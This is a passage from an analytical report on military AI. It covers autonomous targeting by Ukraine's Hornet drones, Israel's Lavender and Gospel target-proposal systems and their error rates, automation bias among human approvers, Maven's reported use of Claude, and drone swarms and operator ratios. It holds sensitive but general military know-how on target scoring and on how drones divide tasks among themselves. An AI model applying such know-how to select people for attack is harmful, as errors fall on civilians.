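According to some accounts, a person chooses the target. UNITED24 Media reports that the software highlights objects and an operator, connected through the Starlink satellite network, approves a target before the drone attacks. A source close to Perennial Autonomy told Janes in April that the company does not support fully autonomous target selection or engagement. The source was discussing the Bumblebee, a smaller drone from the same company whose operator chooses from targets the software identifies, but the policy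 probably applies to the Hornet too.

Other sources describe something closer to the drone sent to an area to find any truck. Teslova (2026), relaying a BBC report, quotes Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, as saying that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough target area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto Russian military targets "as they find them". The software was trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. Janes' reference work lists autonomous detection, tracking and engagement among the Hornet's functions.

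Both descriptions could be accurate. Brown's wording doesn't rule out an operator approving the target at the last moment, and the drone may have several modes. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, reports that the Hornet recognises military targets automatically and can steer to a hit after its operator has lost contact. This is terminal guidance if the operator had already approved the target, but if the drone lost contact before finding a target and still attacked, the software chose the target.

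An operator has little time to decide whether a Hornet should attack. Russian analyses of wreckage, summarised in Aktuálně.cz's *Pět metrů nad zemí a dvousetkilometrová rychlost*, found that the Hornet locks on from about 500 metres and attacks at 200 km/h, so it covers that distance in about nine seconds. An operator with a good video link can approve an attack on a truck in that time, but it's hard to see how one operator could do so for a large group of Hornets at once.

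The same analyses describe a control channel that uses LoRa, a radio standard for sending small amounts of data over long distances. LoRa is too slow for live video, so an operator without Starlink would have to judge from a still picture at best. According to Aktuálně.cz, the drone does not need a constant connection.

Russian statements about the Hornet are of limited use. In July the drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin told the state broadcaster Vesti that the Americans had left the choice of target entirely to program code, so the drone could hit a bus full of children (Фещук, 2026, *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet*). By October he was calling the drone's "smart AI" a myth and saying that it used preset algorithms for navigation and recognition (Lenta.ru, 2026, *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли*). The two claims are compatible, since a preset algorithm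 can choose a target. But the first served to portray Ukraine as reckless and the second to make its weapon look unimpressive, and the published reports of his remarks cite no code from a captured drone.

Ukraine's official position is that it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. But shortly after he lost his post as defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov told The Times that Ukraine had recently tested a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea. He said its drones attacked fuel depots and military equipment and killed no civilians. Officials can maintain that a test does not count as fielding such weapons, but the drones attacked real targets in the war.

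After its September trial of guidance modules, the ministry said that a human makes the decision to use the technology, according to Hindustan Times. This assurance is also less definite than it sounds, because it would cover a soldier who launches a Hornet towards a road and leaves it to find a truck.

On the public evidence, a person probably approves the target in many Hornet strikes, and the software may select it in some others. Whether a person or the software chooses matters most on the roads where the Hornet has had its greatest effect. One is the highway from Rostov to Crimea, which runs through Mariupol, Melitopol and other occupied cities where civilians live. Aktuálně.cz describes it as a graveyard of Russian trucks, with fuel tankers the main target. Crimea was already rationing fuel.

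## Software that proposes targets for people to approve

An operator has only seconds to approve a Hornet's attack, because the drone is already diving at its target. Other software proposes targets hours or weeks before anyone launches a weapon, but Israeli intelligence officers said they often still had little time to consider targets in Gaza. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each man before authorising the bombing of that man's home.

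A person approves each target that the Israeli tools propose, but if approvers almost never reject a proposal, the software largely determines who gets attacked. The Israeli military has given no figure for how often approvers reject proposals.

### From surveillance data to a list

Software that proposes targets starts with data about people or buildings. In Gaza, the data include phone locations, drone footage, payments and family ties, according to *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), an interview about their research on the laws of war. A program trained on known cases gives each person or building a score. Officers set a threshold, everything above it goes on a list, and someone approves or rejects each entry.

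According to Human Rights Watch (2024), a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, probably describes the training method. In this method, positive-unlabelled learning, the developers label people whom the military already believes to be militants. Everyone else stays unlabelled, because nobody has established which of them are civilians. The program finds characteristics that are more common among the labelled people and scores everyone else on how closely they match. Because the training data contains no confirmed civilians, somebody has to investigate a sample of the people the program flags to measure how often it flags civilians.

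Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, described a similar "target machine" in a 2021 book. A person's score could rise if he shared a chat group with a known militant, changed phones every few months or moved house often.

Each of these is a weak clue where militants are rare. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, and Israel estimated that about 30,000 of them were Hamas members. Suppose each characteristic applies to 60 percent of militants and 10 percent of everyone else, independently of the others (the percentages are invented):

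| Who goes on the list | Militants | Other people | Militants' share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with one particular characteristic | 18,000 | 227,000 | 7% |
| Anyone with two | 10,800 | 22,700 | 32% |
| Anyone with three | 6,480 | 2,270 | 74% |
| Anyone with three, once war has made each twice as common among other people | 6,480 | 18,160 | 26% |

Requiring more characteristics makes the list more accurate but leaves out most of the militants. War can also make a list less accurate even if the required characteristics stay the same. An officer quoted in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) said that in wartime Palestinians change phones all the time, lose them or give them to friends and wives.

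The threshold matters at least as much as the software. Sylvia (2025) points out that a low threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate even if the software is good. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said the army lowered the threshold for attack on days when it ran out of targets, because superiors were shouting for more.

### Buildings, people and phones

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures as targets. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) first used it in an operation in 2021 and describe it as a tool that merges data from many sources and suggests which objects an analyst should research (IDF, 2024).

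According to the officers, Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant.

The tool reported as "Where's Daddy?" tracks the phones of people already on a list and alerts an officer when one of them enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm any other technical details.

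The programs for buildings and people overlap more than these descriptions suggest. The Jerusalem Post, relaying a Washington Post investigation, reports that estimates from Lavender and other programs fed into the Gospel, which analysts could query. Presumably a man's score could help put his house on the list of buildings.

Using the tools one after another also compounds their errors. Suppose the list is right about a man 90 percent of the time, and the chances that he still has his own phone and that he is still at home when the bomb lands are also 90 percent each. If the errors are independent, the strike hits a militant in about 73 percent of cases (0.9³). Only the first rate comes from the officers, but B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man.

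### How many targets the Gospel added

The best-known claim about the Gospel's speed comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military. In an interview quoted in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, he said that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, while in the May 2021 operation its AI-based targeting centre produced 100 new ones a day. Taken literally, that is a 730-fold increase. The army's strikes in earlier operations show that he can't have meant all targets:

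| Operation in Gaza | Targets struck | Length | Average per day (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3,400 | 22 days | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 days | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 days | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 days | 136 |
| First 35 days of the war that began in October 2023 | 15,000 | 35 days | 429 |

At 50 targets a year, the army would have needed more than a century to prepare those it struck in 2014, so Kochavi probably meant a narrower category, such as targets analysts had researched in peacetime.

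The daily rate in 2023 was two to four times higher than in the earlier operations. The rate in 2021, during the first operation to use the Gospel, was unremarkable. The software's main effect may have been to let the bombing continue for longer. Intelligence officers told +972 that in 2014 and 2021 the air force had run out of targets of military value after ten days to three weeks. In 2023 a senior military official said the army could now generate targets faster than it attacked them.

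Policy also raised the number of targets, because the military chose to bomb kinds of buildings that can be listed without machine learning. By its own count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days were "power targets", a category that includes residential towers, banks and government offices.

### The officers' figures and the army's denial

The most quoted figures on Lavender come from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Four of them said Lavender had marked some 37,000 people, most of them junior militants. B. said this was the peak and that the number changed all the time with the threshold. McKernan and Davies (2024), in *‘The machine did it coldly’*, gave the same figure in The Guardian, apparently from the same officers, so this is not independent confirmation. Fortune (2024) said it could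 not verify the officers' account.

The figure of 20 seconds comes from B., but other officers also said that the only check on a junior target was whether he was male. The army believed that the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake.

The error rate comes from a check about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff investigated a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and judged that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the list without examining the raw intelligence behind it.

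The officers disagree about what happened next. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which would mean it ended about when the army approved the list. Another said that a few weeks into the war the army put everyone Lavender had marked, tens of thousands of people, into the tracking programs. It is therefore unknown how many of the 37,000 the army attacked.

The Israeli military rejects most of these claims. In a statement that The Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it calls Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and denies that the database is a list of confirmed militants whom the army may attack. The military says that analysts must examine each target independently and that it has no AI system that identifies terrorists or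 tries to predict whether a person is one.

That last denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200. He described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He also said that people make the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or used the same technology. In its current explanation, last updated in October 2026, the IDF still calls Lavender a database, but now denies only that the tools select targets autonomously or serve as the sole basis for a target. That wording is consistent with a database of scores.

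No one disputes that both tools exist, that analysts use them to search for targets, or that a person has to approve each one. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) adds that the military doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The dispute is over whether Lavender scores people, whether the 37,000 were marked for attack, and whether analysts examined each case. On the last point, the army mostly cites its rules while the officers describe what they did, and both accounts could be accurate if the army let officers skip the procedure. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot settle such questions without full access to the systems.

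### Ten percent of 37,000

If 10 percent of the names on a list of 37,000 were wrong, 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

The 10 percent is a share of the people Lavender marked, not of everyone it scored. If it had misclassified 10 percent of the whole population, it would have marked some 227,000 people who were not militants. To mark only 3,700 by mistake, it had to classify more than 99.8 percent of non-militants correctly. Software that is accurate by ordinary standards can therefore still put thousands of the wrong people on a list.

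The estimate of 3,700 is also uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people and 30 were wrongly identified, the true error rate could plausibly have been between 7 and 14 percent, or about 2,600 to 5,100 people. A bigger problem is that the sample measures the error rate only at the threshold in use when staff took it. Suppose a threshold produces 20,000 names, 10 percent of them wrong, and lowering it adds 17,000 names with lower scores, 30 percent of them wrong. Then 7,100 of the 37,000 names are wrong, or 19 percent.

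If 10 percent of the names were errors, the other 33,300 would all have been militants, more than the 30,000 members Israel thought Hamas had. Members of Islamic Jihad, whom Lavender was also meant to find, would account for some of the difference. Even so, the software would have had to find nearly every militant in Gaza, including junior ones whom Israel had not routinely tracked. More likely, the error rate at the peak was above 10 percent or the army was using a broad definition of a Hamas operative. B. said that at times a broader definition brought in police officers and civil defence workers. Somebody who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included such people too.

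A person wrongly listed was not necessarily killed, since the army may not have attacked everyone on the list. Most of the civilians at risk were also not on the list. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. If 10 of the intended targets in 100 strikes were civilians, and each strike also killed three of the target's relatives, far fewer than that limit, the strikes would kill 310 civilians. A perfect list would save only 40 of them, the 10 people wrongly targeted and their 30 relatives.

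This calculation supports the view of David Omand, a former head of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, who told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because machines were malfunctioning. But the software and the rules are hard to separate, because permission to bomb the homes of junior militants has little effect if analysts can find only a few dozen of them, as when officers researched each target by hand.

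### Whether a brief approval is control

Even a conscientious officer who checks only that targets are male will approve a civil defence worker or a militant's brother if the software wrongly proposes them. B. said that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

The officers explained the short checks by the number of targets and the lack of time. A longer check would have taken a lot of work, but not an impossible amount:

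| Time spent on each person | Total for 37,000 people | With 100 analysts working 8 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | about 2 hours |
| 10 minutes | 6,170 hours | 8 days |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | 46 days |

The army's targeting centre had hundreds of staff, according to Kochavi. They could probably have spent ten minutes on each name, but this would have slowed the bombing. One officer defended the decision not to do so, saying that a junior militant wasn't worth the manpower and that the army had to accept the margin of error.

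More time helps only if people use it to question the software. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task in which some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. Those participants missed events that the aid failed to report. They also followed its wrong recommendations when other instruments, which they knew to be fully reliable, contradicted the aid. Participants without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

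For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, a task closer to targeting, with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. That is some reason to think training could help. Neither experiment tested intelligence officers under the pressure of war, which would probably make them defer more.

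Approvers are sometimes right to defer to the software. If it is right 90 percent of the time and a tired officer's hunches are right less often, overruling it on a hunch makes the target list less accurate. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. An approver improves the list only if he has information the program lacked, such as a recent phone call or a neighbour's report, and the officers said they were not required to look for any.

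The military responds that no single person makes the decision. Under its rules, an analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after weighing the expected harm to civilians. In a Washington Post report carried by the NZ Herald, the military says the tools have, if anything, "minimised collateral damage".

Several reviewers can catch many more errors than one if they work from different information. If an analyst catches half of 3,700 errors and an officer independently catches half of the rest, 925 remain. If the officer reads only the analyst's summary, he may catch none, and 1,850 remain. Former senior officials told Ynetnews that reports to commanders often left out whether information came from people or AI. One doubted that even the person who prepared the report knew. A commander who doesn't know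 which information came from the software can't give it extra scrutiny.

Legal review also depends on the rules reviewers apply. The officers said the limit on civilian deaths was the same for every strike on a suspected junior militant and was not assessed case by case. The military denies this and says it assesses each strike separately. If the officers are right, a lawyer could have confirmed that every strike complied with the limit without giving civilians any protection beyond the limit itself.

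### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent accounts mostly support the officers' description of loose rules, but contain less about the software. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* summarises interviews with former intelligence personnel by the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. The personnel said that after October 2023, reservists who had never served in intelligence sat in the Targeting Directorate looking for the least important targets, and marked people who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook. People can do this without a program, so removing Lavender would not by itself have made targeting careful.

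A newer +972 investigation reaches harsher conclusions, according to TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*. TRT Haber is a Turkish state broadcaster whose headline calls the Israeli army genocidal. According to its summary, when the army killed someone the software had marked, it recorded that person as a terrorist, which made it impossible to learn from mistakes. If that is right, the 90 percent figure from October 2023 may be the only measure of error the army ever had. The summary adds that by August 2026 the army had examined only about 150 cases out of tens of thousands of strikes, and that no senior officer had stood trial.

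At a London conference in 2026, an executive of the Israeli arms maker Elbit showed a slide on the Israeli army's digital command system, Tzayad. It listed 850,000 "real-time intel targets" registered on all fronts between October 2023 and the end of 2025, or about 1,000 a day. *850,000 Marked*, published by Al-Ahed News, an outlet close to Hezbollah, reports the slide and Elbit's later explanation that the figure reflected processed operational data, not actual enemy targets. This is plausible, since a system that logs every detection would count the same vehicle many times. The slide also listed about 46,000 real-time strikes, which is 5 percent of the 850,000. Elbit said that a person still made the final decisions. It also said the system had cut the time to coordinate a strike from as much as 50 minutes to as little as one, which leaves little time for a second person to review the decision.

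When Israel and the United States bombed Iran in March 2026, some commentators claimed that Israel was again choosing targets by AI without human oversight. Common Dreams' *Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets* (2026) quotes Trita Parsi of the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, who argued that Israel had bombed Police Park in Tehran because software misidentified it as a government building. This is a guess, since a hurried analyst with a map could make the same mistake.

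### Maven and Ukraine's video analysis

The closest American equivalent is Maven. The Pentagon started the project in 2017 to recognise objects in drone video, and it has grown into a system that combines data from many sensors on one map and helps staff turn detections into proposed strikes. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, list it as deployed, alongside Lavender. They also warn that commanders may defer to faulty AI advice, though they did not measure this.

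In March 2026 The Washington Post reported, citing unnamed people, that Maven had suggested hundreds of targets for the American strikes on Iran and ranked them by importance. It used Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, to help do this. The Pentagon says its AI does not select targets autonomously, which can still be true if officers approved each one. But staff who work down a ranked list look most carefully, or only, at the first entries, so the ranking influences what they attack.

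Ukraine's software has the simpler job of picking out Russian equipment in drone footage. The defence ministry says this saves analysts up to 90 percent of the time they spend on detection, a figure that doesn't measure accuracy. If detection takes up half of an analyst's job, the whole job shrinks by at most 45 percent.

A quick approval can give an analyst real control over some kinds of proposed target and almost none over others. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm that a box on the screen contains a tank, but not to establish that a man belongs to an armed group, because membership isn't visible in a picture. Maven's proposals include both air-defence batteries, which are easy to recognise, and office buildings, whose purpose is harder to identify.

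The main weakness of video analysis software is that it overlooks some objects. An analyst who watches only the clips the software flags will not see a tank it missed. An army that mainly wants more targets can tolerate this, but it matters if the software overlooks a civilian car beside the tank.

### Language models and the Anthropic dispute

A language model such as Claude does a different part of the work. It can summarise thousands of reports, answer an officer's questions about them and draft plans. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list two military examples, the American Defense Llama and the Chinese army's ChatBIT, but class both as demonstrations, based on public information up to 2024. If the report about Maven is right, American forces have since used a language model in war.

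A language model's output is harder to approve than a box drawn around a tank in an image. A summary may leave out the one report that a building is now a school, and a reader can't notice the omission without going back to the original reports, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary. The output also doesn't always come with a score to which officers could apply a threshold.

In February 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over what the military could do with Claude. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons, but he did not rule out the weapons in future. The Pentagon replied that it had no wish to use Claude for either purpose, but that a supplier should not decide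 which lawful operations the military may carry out.

Neither side gave way, and at the end of the month President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

The Pentagon's argument has some merit, because elected governments normally make the rules for their armed forces, and a company's terms of service are a poor substitute for law. But American policy permits autonomous weapons, so "all lawful uses" would include them whatever the Pentagon currently intends. A manufacturer may also know better than its customer where its product fails.

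Anthropic's exception applied to weapons that attack without a person's approval. It did not stop the military from using Claude to propose targets for officers to approve, and the company set no minimum time for an officer to look at each target.

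## How many machines one person controls

The ratio of people to machines is the number of people a force needs for each machine it operates at one time, and it is separate from autonomy. An army can require a person to approve every attack and still need few people, if little other work is left for them. For example, a pilot who approves every strike by five bomber drones does the work of five pilots, though the drones are not autonomous weapons. A drone that chooses its own target may still need several people to assemble, arm and launch it.

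Claims about this ratio often count only the operator, which makes the saving look larger than it is.

### Everyone behind one drone

New pilots in Ukraine's 4th Heavy Brigade join a three-person drone section, according to Kyiv Post. RSI Europe likewise lists a pilot, a navigator and an explosives engineer as the core of an FPV team. The table's numbers follow RSI Europe's description, while the last column is an estimate.

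| Role | People | Could several drones in the air share them? |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 1 | Only if software does most of the flying |
| Navigator | 1 | Only if software does most of the guiding |
| Explosives engineer | 1 | Yes, if the team spaces out its launches |
| Pilot of a relay drone | 0 or 1 | Yes |
| Driver, if the team moves around | 0 or 1 | Yes |
| Reconnaissance crew | 2 or 3 | Yes |
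| Fire support officer | 1 | Yes |

One drone takes six to nine people in total, not counting whoever repairs it. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article reprinted in The Straits Times, gives a figure of up to six people to control and maintain even the smallest drone, unless it flies a programmed path.

Ukraine's armed forces say about 80,000 people take part in drone operations in some way. Drone operators estimated for Kyiv Post that 25,000 to 40,000 people fly drones in combat, which would mean one pilot for every two to three people involved. The Unmanned Systems Forces recruit in a similar proportion, with about two non-flying posts for each pilot's post.

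These proportions limit how much labour an army can save by replacing pilots. If one pilot could do the work of five, a unit with five pilots and ten other people would need 11 people instead of 15. Cutting the number of pilots by 80 percent would therefore shrink the unit by only 27 percent. To save much more, the unit would also have to automate the work of navigators and ground crews.

Launching is hard to automate. The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways* (2026) describes a team assembling Zozulia attack drones, each the size of a small car, and lifting them onto a catapult one by one. Operators who can be anywhere in Ukraine then fly them over satellite internet. The team worked by the light of a dozen headlamps, which suggests about a dozen people, though visitors may have worn some of them. Yevhen Lesin of Ukraine's 412th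 Nemesis brigade warned that automated launch from ground robots needs more people rather than fewer, according to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*. Ground crews also matter to the question of defection, because drones cannot attack unless someone arms them.

### Sharing one pilot's attention

The number of drones a pilot can handle depends on how much of each flight needs the pilot's attention. If the drones need the pilot at different times, the upper limit is the length of a flight divided by the time the pilot spends on it. A pilot who steers an FPV drone from launch to impact can fly only one at a time.

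Heavy bombers leave their pilots much more free time. Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian bomber unit, attacks targets 35 to 60 kilometres away, a flight of more than 25 minutes each way. With the unit's route-planning software, one pilot can handle up to five bombers, connecting to each for a few minutes to line up the strike. If each strike takes five minutes of the pilot's time during a 55-minute flight, one pilot could handle at most 11 bombers.

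Staying below the limit reduces the chance that several bombers will need the pilot at once. If bombers needed him at random moments, two or more would need him at the same time about 7 percent of the time with five bombers and about 26 percent with 11. Careful scheduling would reduce these clashes, but jamming or bad weather could make every bomber need help together. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* also puts the practical limit for human pilots at about five drones.

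Lasar's Group therefore shows that an army can keep a person involved in every strike with far fewer pilots. Ukraine's defence ministry describes a similar arrangement for cargo drones in UNN's *Group control of drones has allowed the delivery of supplies*. The operator marks an area on a map, software plans routes that avoid collisions, and the drones take off one after another. The operator takes manual control only for the last minutes of each flight. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month, although extra drones or better weather could also have contributed.

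For now, automation may save the most labour in reconnaissance. With a module from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, a small Mavic drone flies to an observation point, stays for 30 to 40 minutes and returns, while the pilot only turns the camera. The company's chief executive, Andrii Chulyk, said that reconnaissance accounts for 70 to 80 percent of the current need for autonomy. He sells the modules, but if his estimate is roughly right, much of the labour saved by software will be on unarmed drones.

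### Drones that divide the work

A swarm is a group of machines that divide tasks among themselves. Lasar's bombers are not a swarm, because the pilot directs each strike. Nor are 300 Shaheds that Russia launches in one night, if each flies to its own coordinates. If defenders shoot down one of those Shaheds, nothing else attacks its target unless planners sent a spare, whereas in a swarm another drone can take over.

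Drones can divide targets among themselves by each estimating how hard every target is to reach, for example by distance, and sharing the estimates. Suppose drone A is 2 km from a gun and 3 km from a trench, while drone B is 3 km from the gun and 7 km from the trench. If A takes the gun because it is nearer, B has to fly to the trench, and together they cover 9 km. If they compare all four distances, A takes the trench and B takes the gun, for a total of 6 km. If A's battery then runs low, B can repeat the calculation alone and attack whichever target has priority.

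Some weapons use much simpler rules. Britain's Brimstone missile, in service for more than 20 years, can fly in salvoes in which the first missile attacks the most important target, the second attacks the next most important, and so on. Russia's V2U drones have wings of different colours that mark each drone's place in the order. If the second drone sees the first one miss, it attacks the same target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may attack out of turn, and the drones behind may follow it.

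Serhii Kupriienko, who heads Swarmer Global, part of a Ukrainian-founded software company, uses a stricter definition. He told Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, that every drone in a swarm has full information about all the others and no drone leads. This makes the group harder to destroy but puts a heavy load on its radio network. The Straits Times article cites Ukrainian analysts who thought mature swarms of tens of drones were still two or three years away, largely because such networks are hard to enlarge. Jamming, the problem that made armies want automation, can also cut the links between drones in a swarm.

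### Three drones in combat

The best evidence of swarms in combat comes from a Ukrainian officer who told The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that his unit had used Swarmer's software in more than 100 operations, usually with three drones. Typically, one drone scouts a Russian trench and the other two attack it. *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2025) reports that other units had flown up to eight drones together and that the software had run up to 25 in tests.

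The officer said that such a mission needs three people (a planner, an operator and a navigator) instead of the nine in three ordinary three-person teams. But the smaller crew has no explosives engineer, so the comparison may leave out people who work on the ground. Adding one engineer would bring the crew to four, still less than half the usual number.

Swarmer's technology has reportedly been used in more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, but many of these probably did not involve drones sharing tasks. Kupriienko says a swarm can include 690 drones. Kryzhanivska had earlier given 690 as the limit on simultaneous connections to the system, so the figure describes the software's capacity, not the size of a swarm that anyone has flown. In May 2026 Danylo Tsvok, director of Ukraine's Defence AI Center, still described swarms as in the test phase, according to blue News' *Ukraine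 relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026).

Accounts also differ on who chooses the targets. Swarmer's chief executive, Alex Fink, said that human pilots either attack manually or select targets for the drones. Kupriienko described a hypothetical group of ten drones ordered to find and strike tanks or jamming systems in a given area. The person who set the task would be responsible for making sure no civilians were there. He also said that a human can intervene with one drone but not with a swarm. The ten drones in his example would be autonomous weapons under both the Pentagon and Red Cross definitions.

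Approving targets one at a time takes longer as the group of drones grows. The table uses the 20 seconds per target that the Israeli officer B. described, and assumes one target per drone. It also counts the pairs of drones that would need current information about each other under Kupriienko's definition.

| Drones in the group | Basis for the number | Pairs of drones | Time for one person to approve every target |
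|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Usual size in one Ukrainian unit | 3 | 1 minute |
| 8 | Largest reported in those combat missions | 28 | under 3 minutes |
| 25 | Swarmer's tests | 300 | about 8 minutes |
| 200 | Chinese state television | 19,900 | 67 minutes |

Someone who controls 200 drones in a fast attack cannot examine each target even briefly. They can approve targets in batches or let the software choose.

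Cost may slow the spread of swarms too. Chulyk estimated that an FPV drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000, compared with about $700 for a piloted night drone with terminal guidance. On equipment costs alone, the swarm drone would have to hit roughly three to four times as often to be worthwhile. Yaroslav Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law called swarms "completely overrated", though his company sells the cheaper guidance modules.

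An army that already has suitable computers on its drones may need only new software to let one person control several at once. In January 2026 the Pentagon released a video of several FPV drones hitting targets in quick succession using Auterion's Nemyx program. If a drone is lost, Nemyx can reassign its target to another. The program runs on Skynode computers, and Ukraine's new Shrike drones carry a computer from that family.

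### A fighter pilot's order

The U.S. Air Force has tested whether a pilot can direct an uncrewed jet while flying a fighter. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave general orders to a YFQ-44A, one of the uncrewed combat aircraft the Air Force is buying. The YFQ-44A's software turned the orders into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Stassis (2026) reports in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that the Air Force compared the pilot to a quarterback.

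The announcement is good evidence that the test happened, but the test involved only one YFQ-44A, so the pilot commanded two aircraft, the F-22 and the drone. The Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, the combat tasks or details of the software, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. It is still unclear how many more aircraft a pilot could direct in a real fight.

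After a live-fire test in July, the U.S. Air Force stated in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that these aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that a human operator makes every decision to release a weapon. If that policy lasts, the programme could reduce the number of pilots per aircraft without producing autonomous weapons.

### Larger swarms that nobody has verified

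An article in *Военная мысль* ("Military Thought"), the Russian defence ministry's journal, claimed in July 2026 that Russia had used much larger swarms in combat. According to VPK.name, a Russian military news site, groups of 20 to 30 Geran-2 drones had supposedly divided themselves into scouts, decoys and attackers in February 2026 and overloaded Ukrainian air defences by 300 to 400 percent.

If a defence can handle six drones at a time, any 24 to 30 drones will exceed its capacity by 300 to 400 percent, whether or not they share tasks, so the percentage is not evidence of a swarm. Planners can also assign decoys and attackers before launch, which would look much like a swarm from the ground. Russia has some of the technology a swarm needs, since its forces began using networks in 2025 in which nearby drones relay each other's signals, as Hindustan Times reports. But such a network can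 also carry a distant pilot's commands. Code from several drones in one group would be much better evidence of a swarm.

The Chinese claim is larger, but it concerns a test rather than combat. On 20 January 2026, state television reported that one soldier could control more than 200 National University of Defense Technology drones. Algorithms assign tasks and switch drones between reconnaissance, diversion and attack, according to Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch*. Hindustan Times notes that nobody has independently verified the claim.

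The Chinese state company CETC claims that one person can control 96 drones. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) quotes CETC engineers as saying that the drones can complete a mission together "even with zero signal". This is plausible if it means that the drones have no link to the operator. If they also cannot signal each other, they have to follow a plan made earlier or watch each other with cameras, as the V2Us do. Launching 200 drones from one control panel is much easier than having them redistribute targets while an enemy jams them and shoots some down.

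### Robots on the ground

Ukraine uses ground robots far more than it is known to use swarms. President Zelensky announced in 2026 that Ukrainian forces had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, that the Russians there had surrendered, and that Ukraine had suffered no casualties. He said ground robots had completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of the year, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026).

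The defence ministry's later figures total slightly more, 24,543 for the quarter. They rise steadily from 7,511 missions in January to 31,398 in October, as listed in Слово и дело's *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026). Units log these missions in DELTA and earn points for them, so the count has the same strengths and weaknesses as the count of drone strikes. It covers supply and evacuation, and the vast majority of missions are simple supply runs, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026).

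People probably steered most of the robots that captured the position. The Decoder cites a comparable attack near Lyptsi in December 2024, well over a year earlier, in which operators controlled the robots by hand. More recently, in September 2026, Oleh Fedoryshyn of the Ukrainian manufacturer DevDroid said that his company's robots drove themselves only across short stretches without a radio link, after which the operator took over again. A bomber meets few obstacles on its way to a target, but a robot on a cratered dirt road can get stuck at any moment, so its operator has much less time for a second machine.

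A robot can also remove soldiers from danger without reducing the number needed. UNN's *A ground drone of the Third Army Corps held a position* describes a DevDroid robot with a machine gun that defended a position for 45 days. Soldiers controlled it from shelters, despite the words "on its own" in the headline. If soldiers watched its cameras around the clock in eight-hour shifts, this one robot would have needed three operators, plus people to reload and repair it.

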